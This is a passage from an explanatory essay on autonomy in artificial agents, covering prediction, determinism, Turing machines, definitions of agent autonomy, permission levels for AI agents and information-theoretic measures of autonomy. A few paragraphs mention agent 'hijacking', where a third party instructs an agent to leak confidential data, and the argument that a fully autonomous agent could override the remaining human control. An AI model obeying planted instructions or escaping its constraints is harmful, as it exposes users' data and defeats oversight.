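# Autonomy in Artificial Agents and the Limits of Predicting What They Will Do

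## Agents, observers and what it means to predict or verify

Engineers, biologists and philosophers call an agent autonomous when its actions depend on something of its own, such as a goal, a memory or a calculation it carries out, and not only on what happens around it. Many of them also expect such an agent to be hard to predict, because a person outside the system seems badly placed to predict actions whose causes lie inside it. But "outside" and "predict" can each mean several things. Control theory, the philosophical debate about determinism, and the theory of computation that Alan Turing founded in 1936 all bear on the matter.

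### The agent and its environment

The textbook section *Agents and Environments* counts anything that acts in an environment as an agent, including a dog, a worm, a lamp and a corporation. To predict what an agent will do, it helps to describe it in more detail. An agent receives inputs from its environment, keeps an internal state and produces actions that affect the environment. The internal state is whatever the agent carries from one step to the next, and the transition function is the rule that determines the next internal state from the current state and input. Even a thermostat has both. *Agent Design Space*, from the same textbook, describes a thermostat that stays in its current state when the room is comfortable, so the heater can be on in one room and off in another at the same temperature.

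A delivery robot in an office building, for example, has a battery that holds 10 units. Delivering a parcel to the near office uses 1 unit, and delivering one to the far office uses 2. At each step, the robot is programmed to return to its dock and recharge to 10 if its battery level is 3 or below, and to deliver the next parcel if the level is above 3. Nothing on the casing shows the level or this threshold. If every parcel goes to the far office, a fully charged robot delivers at levels 10, 8, 6 and 4, recharges at level 2, and then repeats the cycle.

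Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, write such an arrangement as two coupled machines. The agent has a set X of internal states, a readout function r that gives its action in each state, and an update function u that gives its next state from its present state x and a sensor reading s. For the robot, X is the set of levels from 0 to 10, and s is the charge that a trip has used. The function u(x, s) equals 10 when x is 3 or less and x − s otherwise. The environment has states of its own (here, the queue of parcels) and an evolution function e, which takes the environment's state y and the agent's action and returns a new state y′ and a sensor reading. Joined together, the two form one closed system with a single rule:

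h(x, y) = (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

Virgo and colleagues point out that nothing in the mathematics marks one side as the agent. Somebody has to choose the agent's boundary, and *Autonomy* (2008) takes that boundary as given before measuring autonomy by mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

### Determinism and chance

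The robot is deterministic, meaning that its present state and input allow only one next state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes determinism similarly for a whole world, in which natural law and the way things are at one time fix what happens afterwards. For a random agent, the rule gives a probability distribution over next states instead. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) models the coupled pair this way, with the agent's next state drawn from a distribution that depends on its present state and on what reaches it from the environment. The robot would be a random agent if it tossed a coin at level 3 to choose between parcel and dock.

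When an observer cannot see everything, whether to attribute an unpredictable outcome to chance or to ignorance is partly a choice of model. *Agent Design Space* notes that one can describe a random system as a deterministic one whose effects depend on unobserved features. For example, a wheel's random slips can be modeled as the effect of polished patches that the observer cannot see.

*Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* distinguishes determinism, which concerns how nature behaves, from predictability, which concerns what people can observe, analyse and compute. Pierre-Simon Laplace encouraged people to treat the two as one by imagining an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and for which nothing, past or future, would be uncertain. According to the encyclopedia entry, neither implies the other for finite observers inside the world. The coin-tossing robot shows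 that predictability does not imply determinism, since the robot is not deterministic, yet anyone who can read its battery can predict it perfectly at every level except 3.

### Three observers

Suppose a visitor, a receptionist and an engineer all try to predict the original robot, the one without the coin.

The visitor sees only the robot's surroundings, which are the corridor and a parcel for the far office. In a long run of far parcels, this scene looks the same at every step, yet the robot delivers four times and recharges on the fifth step. Studying the corridor more closely will not help the visitor predict when it will recharge. If told that the robot recharges one step in five, the visitor can predict a delivery at every step and be right 80% of the time.

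The receptionist also has a log of the robot's past behaviour, and after a few cycles can predict every action correctly. But the battery has never been at level 3 in the log, so a program that recharges at 2 or below fits the record as well as the real one. The two programs will act differently the first time the robot delivers three far parcels and then a near one after a full charge, which leaves the battery at 3.

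The engineer knows the program and the robot's present state, so can predict its next action without error. To predict later actions, the engineer also needs to know where the parcels are going. At level 5, the robot will certainly deliver its next parcel. It will then deliver another if that parcel was for the near office, or recharge if it was for the far office.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) separates three tasks: predicting the environment's outputs for any actions, predicting the agent's actions for any inputs, and predicting what the two actually do together. Information sufficient for one task may not be sufficient for another, and the two together can be easier to predict than the environment alone. In the paper's example, the environment holds a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin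 toss, another leaves it alone, and the observations report it with some noise. A model that predicts the observations under every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because a longer run of leaving the bit alone keeps producing new degrees of confidence about it. But when the same environment is coupled to a controller with three memory states that never leaves the bit alone for long, a finite model can predict their joint behavior as well as any model could.

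Observers also differ in how much they can compute. The manufacturer could reset the robot's threshold each morning with a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain that a strong generator's output looks random to any observer who lacks the seed and whose computing time grows only polynomially (as some fixed power of the seed's length). Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist but have not proved it. The thresholds would seem random to the receptionist, but the engineer, who has the seed, would calculate each one in advance.

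One could instead judge a system by what the best physically possible observer could predict. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) calls a system predictable, roughly, if some physically possible technology would let an outsider learn enough about it, without destroying it, to calculate well-calibrated probabilities for its future behaviour. Probabilities are well calibrated when the events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. By that standard the coin-tossing robot is predictable, since "one half" is the right forecast at level 3, though that forecast may not help someone who wants to know where the parcel will be in five minutes.

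### Four questions

"Can you predict it?" runs together at least four questions.

What will the robot do next? The engineer compares the battery level with 3 and answers.

When all parcels go to the far office, the engineer has a shortcut for predicting what the robot will do at step t. Counting the first step as step 0, the robot recharges whenever t leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so the engineer knows that it recharges at step 1,000,004 without tracing the earlier steps. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) ask whether such a shortcut always exists. Stephen Wolfram conjectured that for most systems it does not. The lack of such a shortcut is called computational irreducibility.

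The question "Will it ever do X?" has no time limit. Watching the robot can show that it runs flat, but watching alone cannot show that it never will, however long it has kept going. The exception is a closed deterministic system with finitely many states, where watching for long enough can settle the question. If the parcels follow a repeating list of seven, the robot and the list have at most 11 × 7 = 77 joint states. Within 77 steps the pair must return to a state it has already visited, and from there it can only repeat itself.

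Verifying that a parcel-handling robot avoids an outcome X in all circumstances means establishing that it does so from every starting point and for every sequence of parcels, whereas predicting means stating in advance what the robot will do. *Agent Design Space* makes a matching distinction between achievement goals, which must hold in some final state, and maintenance goals, which must hold in every state visited. Its example for a delivery robot, "deliver coffee to Chris and make sure you always have power", contains one of each.

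Virgo and colleagues supply the tools for the second half of that instruction. An observer first marks out a "good set" of joint states, which for the robot is every state with a level above 0. The good set expresses what the observer wants, not a physical property of the machine. The observer then looks for a non-empty set of states inside it that is forward-closed, meaning that a system that starts in the set is still in it one step later, and therefore for ever. Levels 1 to 10, with any queue of parcels, form such a set. A trip that starts at level 4 or above uses at most 2 levels and leaves at least 2, and at level 1, 2 or 3 the robot recharges to 10. So the robot never runs flat as long as the dock works and no trip uses more than 2. The argument fails if the threshold is lowered to 1, because at level 2 the robot may set out with a far parcel and arrive at level 0.

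The engineer reached this guarantee without knowing any of the future parcels, and still cannot say what the robot will do at step 50. An observer can therefore be unable to answer one of these questions while being certain of the answer to another.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of instructions that somebody can follow step by step without ingenuity, because the list always determines what to do next. Turing made the idea precise with an imaginary device, the Turing machine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes in detail. The machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each state and scanned symbol, a finite table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter. A machine needs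 only two rules to mark every other square of a blank tape forever: in state 1, leave the square blank, move right and enter state 2; in state 2, print a mark, move right and enter state 1.

The table is a transition function, like the robot's. Turing distinguished these automatic machines from "choice machines", which wait at some steps for an outside operator to decide. An agent on its own resembles a choice machine whose operator is the environment, but a deterministic agent and its environment together run automatically.

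Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that any problem a step-by-step method can solve, some Turing machine can solve too. A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited memory, it can carry out any computation that a computer program can. The robot with its eleven levels is far from Turing-complete. *Agents and Environments* notes that a controller with an unlimited supply of states can compute anything a Turing machine can.

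Turing's definition allows the machine any amount of time and tape, so a proof that no Turing machine can do something rules out every computer anyone could build. But a task that some Turing machine can do may still be impossible in practice, because the computation might need more memory than the atoms of the universe could supply. A class of yes/no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops.

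### Where unpredictability comes from

At least six different things can defeat an observer, and each has its own remedy, where it has one.

- Hidden state: the visitor fails because the battery level is out of sight. A gauge on the casing, together with the threshold, removes the problem.
- Randomness: if the robot tosses a coin, the engineer can give only odds. Replacing the coin with a fixed rule removes this, and so does the seed if the "coin" was a pseudorandom generator all along.
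- Sensitivity to small differences: in a chaotic system a tiny error about the starting state grows until the forecast is worthless. Better measurement postpones the failure (if errors double at each step, halving the first error buys one more step), and only infinite precision would abolish it.
- Cost of computation: the engineer may have everything needed and still finish the calculation after the robot has acted. A faster computer helps, as does a shortcut if there is one.
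- Absence of any algorithm: for some classes of agent, no method answers every question of the form "will it ever do X?". More data and more speed make no difference, but limiting the agent's memory, or asking only about a fixed number of steps, brings the answer back within reach.
- Reaction to the prediction: a robot that reads the forecast and does the opposite makes the forecast false. Keeping the forecast from it is a remedy only if the robot cannot work the forecast out for itself; *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves that for any deterministic predictor with a time limit there is an experiment that runs the predictor on the experiment's own description and then outputs the opposite bit.

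Chaos and undecidability are easy to confuse. According to a distinction quoted in *Biological arrow of time* (2024), a chaotic system amplifies uncertainty about its starting point, while an undecidable one resists long-run prediction even when that point is known exactly. Moore's *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990) showed that a single particle moving in a three-dimensional potential can be equivalent to a Turing machine, so virtually any question about its long-term motion is undecidable even when its initial conditions are known exactly. Such a particle has no goals, and few people would call it autonomous.

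One obstacle to prediction can reduce another. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) proved in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* that a small amount of noise can destroy a system's Turing-completeness. The noise makes the next few steps harder to predict, but it makes previously uncomputable long-run statistics computable.

Of the six, only hidden state has an obvious tie to autonomy, since an agent that acts on something of its own has something an observer may fail to see. In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) makes the much stronger claim that some questions about the future behaviour of any truly autonomous system are undecidable, so that unpredictability from outside is part of what autonomy is. Two examples suggest otherwise. The delivery robot is autonomous, at least in the thin sense of acting on something of its own, yet the engineer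 can predict what it will do, and Moore's particle is unpredictable without being autonomous. This leaves open whether autonomy makes an agent unpredictable or the two merely often occur together.

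## Autonomy defined by goals, control and independence from others

A robot that recharges when its battery runs low is responding to its own internal state, but few people would call it self-governing. In the 1990s, researchers on multi-agent systems (groups of programs or robots that share an environment and pass tasks to one another) tried to define what more autonomy requires, because so many programmers were calling their products agents that the word had almost lost its meaning. Their definitions disagree about what an agent must have of its own, and most have little bearing on predicting what it will do.

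### Goals, control and experience

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi treats autonomy as a relation, so a claim that an agent is autonomous is incomplete unless it says from what. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) distinguishes autonomy from the environment, which an agent has when stimuli alone do not determine its behaviour, from social autonomy, which it has when other agents do not control its goals and actions. *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) adds that an agent is autonomous from another in a particular context and for a particular goal. For example, a delivery robot may be autonomous from a receptionist in deciding when to recharge, but not in deciding where to take parcels. If an engineer can send the robot to its dock by remote control, it is not autonomous from the engineer in deciding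 when to recharge.

An agent that reaches a given goal by its own means has executive autonomy. Castelfranchi reserves the full form, motivational autonomy, for an agent whose goals are also its own. Many systems that engineers call autonomous lack motivational autonomy. A US Department of Defense plan for unmanned vehicles, quoted by Omicini (2018) in *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*, describes a "fully autonomous" system as one that receives goals from humans and turns them into tasks without further help. The plan also ties autonomy to coping with unpredictable situations, but the vehicle itself may be easy to predict for someone who knows its rules and what it will encounter.

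Omicini also lists Castelfranchi's requirements for a fully socially autonomous agent. Its goals do not derive from anyone else's will, and it can choose among them when they conflict. It adopts another agent's goal only by choice, and only because it expects this to serve a goal it already has. (By 2011 Castelfranchi allowed that an agent may, in rare cases, adopt another's goal without expecting any further advantage.) Others cannot insert a goal into it directly. They have to change its beliefs, and they cannot do that with promises or threats, just as one can pay people to say that it is raining but not to believe it. An observer who wants to predict how such an agent will answer a request therefore needs to know what it believes and what it already wants, and the requirements do not rule out knowing both.

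Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, credit Castelfranchi with a much less demanding definition, in which an autonomous agent operates without direct intervention from people or other systems and has some control over its actions and internal state. The source of its goals does not matter. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, objects that people do not control all of their actions or their internal state either, yet nobody seriously doubts that they have some autonomy. Omicini defines control more precisely for software. An ordinary procedure runs when another program calls it, whereas an autonomous agent determines for itself when to run, and only data crosses its boundary. By this definition, an agent could be autonomous without having any goals.

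*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. The agenda counts as the system's own even if somebody else designed it in. *A Conceptual Framework for Agent Definition and Development* (Luck and d'Inverno) repeats a complaint that this definition doesn't explain autonomy itself. The complaint has some merit, because whether a system qualifies depends mostly on whether its actions affect what it senses later.

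Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, call an agent autonomous to the extent that its behaviour is determined by its own experience rather than by knowledge its designer built in. The delivery robot has little autonomy in this sense, because the engineer fixed its threshold in advance. Suppose instead that it sets the threshold to the largest charge that any trip has used so far. In a building with only near offices, the threshold settles at 1, and in one with far offices it settles at 2. Two copies of the same program then act differently at level 2, so to predict what either will do, an observer who has the program must also know the learned threshold or the trips that produced it. The learned threshold can also be too low. If the robot in the first building is at level 2 when its first far parcel arrives, it will set out and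 run flat, which the fixed threshold of 3 made impossible.

### Objects, agents and motivations

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, give the most explicit of these definitions. They write it in Z, a notation from set theory that software engineers use for specifications, and they start from two basic notions. An attribute is any perceivable feature of the world, and an action is an event that changes the environment. They then define:

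- an object, which has a set of attributes and a set of actions it is capable of;
- a goal, which is a set of attributes describing a state of affairs to bring about;
- an agent, which is an object together with at least one goal;
- an autonomous agent, which is an agent together with at least one motivation.

A coffee cup is an object. It is white, stable and made of china, and it can support things and hold liquid. When somebody fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee. The cup satisfies a goal without literally having one. If it stands on a table, of no use to anyone, it goes back to being an object. Observers can disagree about whether a cup is an object or an agent. For example, a waiter who finds a half-full cup of lemon tea has to judge whether it is still storing tea for a customer before clearing it away.

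If agents are defined in this way, the chain of goals must end somewhere. The cup stores coffee because the drinker wants coffee stored, but the drinker's goal could itself come from someone else's request. If every member of the chain took its goal from another, nothing would explain where the goal came from, so Luck and d'Inverno conclude that some agents must generate goals themselves. These are the autonomous agents, and they generate their goals from motivations, which are desires or preferences that do not describe any state of affairs. Greed, for example, has no state of the world that would complete it, but it may lead someone to adopt the goal of robbing a bank, and one can check whether the robbery has happened.

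Their example of an autonomous machine is a robot that fits tyres on a production line and is motivated by achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Achievement normally leads it to generate the goal of attaching tyres. When its power runs low, hunger leads it to replace that goal with recharging, and when it has worked so long that it may overheat, self-preservation leads it to pause. The robot counts as autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them.

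Luck and d'Inverno write that goals derive from motivations, while motivations derive from nothing further and follow "internal inaccessible rules". They do not say to whom the rules are inaccessible. The phrase makes better sense as a claim about the other agents in the system than about every possible observer. A drinker gives a cup a purpose just by pouring, but other agents cannot give an autonomous agent a goal that way and have to persuade it. If the rules were inaccessible to every possible observer, autonomous agents would be unpredictable by definition, yet whoever designed the tyre robot's three motivations can look them up. The 1995 paper also does not explain how motivations produce goals.

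The formal part of the paper supports the weaker reading. An ordinary agent has a function that takes its goals, its percepts and the environment and returns its next actions. For an autonomous agent, the function takes the motivations too:

next actions = autoactions(motivations, goals, percepts, environment).

A function returns one value for each combination of inputs, so an observer who knew the function and all four inputs would know what the agent does next. An autonomous agent whose motivations stay fixed is an ordinary agent, so Luck and d'Inverno suggest viewing an autonomous agent as a succession of non-autonomous ones.

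*Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, which they later wrote with Steve Munroe, shows what such rules could look like. Each motivation has a kind, a strength, and a marker for whether the strength is fixed, and one option is to let the strongest motivation take control. Suppose the tyre robot's achievement motivation has a fixed strength of 5, its hunger equals 10 minus its battery level, and its self-preservation equals one fifth of the number of degrees its motor is above 60°C. At battery level 8 and 70°C the strengths are 5, 2 and 2, so it fits tyres. At level 3 and 70°C they are 5, 7 and 2, so it recharges. At level 3 and 100°C they are 5, 7 and 8, so it pauses. Anyone who knows the formulas, the battery level and the motor temperature can predict the pause, though it may baffle a visitor watching the production line.

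The tyre robot's goals seem to lead back to the engineer who chose its motivations, but people did not choose to get hungry either. Castelfranchi's catalogue of the origins of goals groups evolved drives with engineered motives, separately from the goals that an agent learns, adopts from others or discovers by reasoning. If a motive from outside disqualifies a machine from being autonomous, it is hard to see why it would not disqualify an animal.

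### Four test cases

The definitions classify familiar systems differently. The table applies them to a thermostat, a monthly payroll program, the original delivery robot, and an agent that runs on a language model (a program trained to continue text). Someone has told the agent to find out why a website is slow, and it sets its own subgoals, such as reading the server's logs and timing the database.

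| Autonomy requires | Thermostat | Payroll program | Delivery robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct intervention, control over actions and state (Wooldridge and Jennings) | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes, between approvals |
| Own agenda, with actions that affect later sensing (Franklin and Graesser) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behaviour from own experience (Russell and Norvig) | Hardly | No | Hardly | Partly |
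| Goals not from others (Castelfranchi) | No | No | No | No |
| Motivations that generate goals (Luck and d'Inverno) | No | No | Depends on the description | Arguable |

Researchers disagree about whether thermostats are autonomous. Sanchis notes that Jennings and Wooldridge accept them as autonomous, and Franklin and Graesser do too, remarking that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes. Castelfranchi could grant a thermostat only executive autonomy, because whoever turns the dial sets the goal. Luck and d'Inverno's definition excludes thermostats less securely than it seems to, because it gives no way to determine when a mechanism contains a motivation. One could claim that a thermostat has a motivation called comfort, which generates the goal of heating whenever the room is cold. Wooldridge and Jennings quote a similar case, in which a light switch can be coherently described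 as an agent that passes current when it believes people want it to, but the description is of no use to anyone who knows how the switch works.

A remark near the end of Luck and d'Inverno's paper suggests a better test of autonomy, based on whether the system can modify its goals as circumstances change. The thermostat fails because it always has the same goal, while the tyre robot passes because it switches among several. The delivery robot switches between delivering and recharging, but it passes only if its threshold rule counts as a motivation, like hunger.

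The payroll program fails Franklin and Graesser's test because its output does not normally affect what it senses later, and because it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. A language model that answers a single question fails for much the same reasons. The same model passes if it runs in a loop where each command it runs changes what it reads next. The payroll program is harder to classify under the Wooldridge and Jennings definition, since it needs no help while it runs but somebody has to start it.

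The language-model agent has plenty of executive autonomy, but all its subgoals serve a user's task. It also lacks the filter that Castelfranchi requires between other agents' wishes and its own goals. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe "hijacking", in which a malicious third party instructs an agent to send out confidential information. Such an agent adopts a stranger's goal without needing to be persuaded. One might still argue that training has given the model lasting preferences, for instance against certain requests, and that these work as motivations in Luck and d'Inverno's sense. Under Russell and Norvig's definition, it is also unclear whether the text a model learned from counts as its experience or as knowledge that its designers built in.

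### By degree and in part

Luck and d'Inverno treat autonomy as absolute, so an agent either can generate goals or cannot. Barber and colleagues, whose scheme Sanchis summarises, instead measure how much influence an agent has over decisions about a particular goal. Their four levels, from lowest to highest, are carrying out orders, collaborating, planning for itself, and planning for other agents as well. An agent that decides jointly with two others has less autonomy over that goal than one that decides alone.

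The two approaches can lead to opposite judgements about the same agent at the same moment. In *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe note that an autonomous agent may generate the goal of submitting to another's authority, as people do when they defer to an expert. Such an agent is at the bottom of Barber's scale but still fully autonomous by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe's definition. Even on a relative view, dependence does not always reduce autonomy. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) argue that belonging to an organisation limits an agent but can also give it powers and resources that increase its autonomy.

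Sanchis assesses autonomy for one attribute at a time, such as an agent's ability to move or to copy itself, rather than for the agent as a whole. An agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it can choose nondeterministically among several ways of using it and can change that choice while running. Sanchis built a program that travels through a network of Linux computers and collects the names of the people logged in. A deterministic component picks one of two ways of travelling, a random hop or a round trip. A random component then keeps that choice, switches to the random hop, or selects no travel, which ends the program. The program is autonomous with regard to mobility but not perception, for which it has only one procedure.

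This is the only definition in this section that makes an autonomous agent unpredictable, and it does so by stipulation. Sanchis argues that an agent with only the deterministic component would be a simple program, and that randomness protects the agent from anyone who tries to command it, openly or through its inputs. The second argument has some merit, because a person who knew a fixed rule could steer the agent by choosing its inputs, but keeping the rule secret would protect the agent just as well. The resulting unpredictability is also limited. If the random component keeps the planned choice 80% of the time, an observer who always predicts the planned choice will be right at least 80% of the time.

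### Autonomy as permission

People who grade AI agents today mostly ask how long or how freely a system may act without human approval. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently. They write that it can be controlled through the harness, the software that turns a language model's output into actions and can stop to ask for approval.

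Scales of this sort go back to one with ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). The scale that ARC itself adopts comes from Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), and takes its level names from the role left to the user:

- Operator (level 1): the user directs every action.
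- Collaborator (level 2): user and agent plan and act together, and the user can take over at any point.
- Consultant (level 3): the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- Approver (level 4): the agent involves the user only when it fails or reaches a risky or consequential step.
- Observer (level 5): the user can read the logs and press an emergency stop, but cannot otherwise intervene.

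If a coding agent's owner requires approval before it deletes files or publishes anything, but lets it do the rest, the agent works at level 4. If the owner switches off the approvals and leaves only the logs and the stop button, the agent moves to level 5, although its program, goals and memory have not changed. Its classification would stay the same under every 1990s definition based on where goals come from. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes this distinction explicit for companies by rating an agent's capability and its allowed autonomy on separate five-level scales. The capability rating informs the permission but does not determine it, so a company may allow a very capable agent little autonomy.

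One widely used measurement depends more on the system than on its permissions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks, mostly in software engineering, that an agent can complete by itself 80% of the time, with length measured by how long the tasks take human professionals. Reid and colleagues report that this length has grown rapidly since late 2024. It indicates how much work an owner could hand over to an agent, rather than how much the owner has handed over through permissions.

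The meaning of "fully autonomous" varies just as widely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes full autonomy as a level at which a system performs all tasks without oversight or control, and says no such agents are in operation yet. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* had already placed two systems at its top level in 2025: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which carries out research and writes it up. Both claims can be true, because the 2025 scale measures only how little the user intervenes, and an agent can reach its top level inside a video game.

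Raising an agent's permission level changes how far ahead somebody has to predict, though it does not hide anything in the agent from an observer or make its calculations harder. Someone who approves each step judges one proposed action at a time, while an owner who leaves the agent unsupervised for an hour has to foresee the combined result of hundreds. If each step independently has a 95% chance of going as the owner expects, the chance that 20 steps in a row do so is about 36%.

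Mitchell and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face, make a similar point about compounding errors in their case against fully autonomous agents. They grade agents by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches, picks tools, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that each step up gives away some human control and so increases the risks to people, especially to their safety. At the highest level, an agent free to write and run any code could override whatever control remains. They conclude that developers should stop short of full autonomy, because partly autonomous systems keep some human control and offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

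Mitchell and colleagues base the premise that risk grows with autonomy on a survey of product descriptions, industry studies and news reports, which they sorted by the values at stake. They did not measure rates of harm at each level of autonomy. They also find benefits that grow with autonomy, such as help for people who cannot supervise every step, but judge that the risks outweigh them.

One reply is that an agent's capability is separate from its permissions. An agent that writes and runs its own code on a sealed test machine can do little damage, while one that only picks tools can do a lot if one of the tools transfers money. The ladder records who controls the program's course but not what the program can reach. Mitchell and colleagues partly anticipate this, because their written definition of a fully autonomous agent covers only systems that can run their own code "beyond predefined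 constraints", which would exclude the agent on the sealed machine. They could add that a program able to write any code is also the most likely to find a gap in its constraints. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can establish, before the agent runs, that the constraints will hold against whatever code it writes.

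## Autonomy measured as information

Whether a thermostat has goals or motivations of its own is a matter of interpretation, so definitions of autonomy based on goals leave some cases open. In *Autonomy*, Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost tentatively proposed a definition that does not mention goals. They measure autonomy in bits, calculated from how an agent's internal state changes alongside its environment. For a deterministic agent, one version of this measure equals the uncertainty of an observer who sees the environment but not the agent, so it bears directly on whether autonomous agents are hard to predict.

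### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, because its result is known in advance. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

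The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen and a friend calls out the result. Before the call, there is one bit of uncertainty about the result. A friend who always tells the truth removes all of it, and one who calls at random removes none. A friend who is wrong one time in ten leaves 0.47 bits, so the call provides 0.53 bits of information.

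The value of the call also depends on what the listener already knows. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), measures how much Y adds about X for somebody who already knows Z. It is 0 for a listener with a camera behind the screen, who learns nothing from the call even if the friend is always truthful.

### Two measures and their difference

Let S be the agent's present state, S′ its next state and E the environment's present state. The two measures of autonomy are

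A0 = I(S′; S | E) and A* = I(S′; S).

A0 measures the information that the agent's state adds when the environment's state is already known. It suits an agent that is influenced by its environment but cannot influence it. A* leaves out the environment and suits an agent that fully controls its environment. A more general form of A0 also assumes the environment's recent history is known.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, derive both measures from one quantity, the information that agent and environment jointly provide about the agent's next state. There are two ways to divide it:

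I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E).

The first division attributes to the agent everything the agent's state predicts, and to the environment only what the environment's state adds to that prediction. The second counts the environment first. Anything that either state alone would have predicted is therefore attributed to whichever is counted first.

For example, suppose a machine switches between 0 and 1 at every step and also sets a lamp to its present state. The lamp takes one step to respond, and by then the machine has switched, so the lamp always shows the opposite of the machine's state. Anyone who sees the lamp can work out the state, so A0 is 0 even though the machine depends only on itself. A* is 1 bit, which makes it the better measure here.

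*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) divides the predictability of an outcome into what the agent's observation predicts and what its action adds. The observation is credited first, so an action that follows with certainty from it adds nothing for someone who knows the observation. By this measure, a thermostat that always heats when the room is cold would contribute nothing, however much it warms the room.

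The difference between the two measures of autonomy is

A* − A0 = I(S′; E) − I(S′; E | S).

The last term is the flow of new information from the environment into the agent. When it is 0, the agent is informationally closed, meaning that if you know the agent's present state, also knowing the environment's state doesn't help you predict the agent's next state. A machine that ignores its surroundings is trivially closed. Closure is more interesting when the agent's next state is still correlated with the environment, because the agent must then already carry the relevant information. For this reason Bertschinger and Olbrich named the difference non-trivial informational closure. Biehl and Kanai (2020) say in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* that it may capture an abstract notion of modelling the environment that does not depend on the agent's internal structure.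 However, the lamp machine scores a full bit, and it "models" the lamp only in the sense that it controls it.

### Four one-bit machines

Four machines, each with one bit of internal state, show how the measures behave. In each case, the environment is a fair coin tossed at every step, and the machine's starting state is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The copying machine takes the environment's value, E, as its next state. Knowing E therefore determines the next state, and S gives no information about E. The alternating machine always switches to its other state, so S determines the next state whether or not one knows E. The coin-tossing machine ignores both S and E and tosses an internal coin. The XOR machine enters state 1 if S and E differ and state 0 if they match. Someone who knows only S or only E can only guess its next state, but someone who knows both can predict it with certainty.

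| Machine | Next state | A0 | A* | A* − A0 | Uncertainty for someone who knows E | Uncertainty for someone who knows E and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating | 1 − S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin-tossing | random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | S xor E | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The coin-tossing machine is the least predictable of the four, yet it has no autonomy by either measure. Sanchis's definition made randomness a condition of autonomy, but these measures don't count a random change of state towards an agent's autonomy, because the agent's earlier state did nothing to determine the change.

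The alternating machine has as much autonomy as one bit of state allows, and it is also the easiest to predict in the long run. An observer who sees its internal state once can predict every later step without checking the environment. To predict the XOR machine, the observer must also see each coin toss.

Azadi suggests instead measuring autonomy by comparing the information that flows from agent to environment with the information flowing the other way. The alternating machine would then get no credit for determining itself, since both flows are 0.

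The alternating machine's score depends on what observers are assumed to know. If they knew that it started at 0, there would be no uncertainty about its state at any step, and both measures would be 0. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) calculates the probabilities from the share of time that agent and environment spend in each state over the long run. This gives the alternating machine its full bit wherever it starts, but the bit then represents the uncertainty of an observer who doesn't know which step the machine is on.

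### Autonomy as an observer's uncertainty

The last two columns of the table explain the third. By the definition of conditional mutual information,

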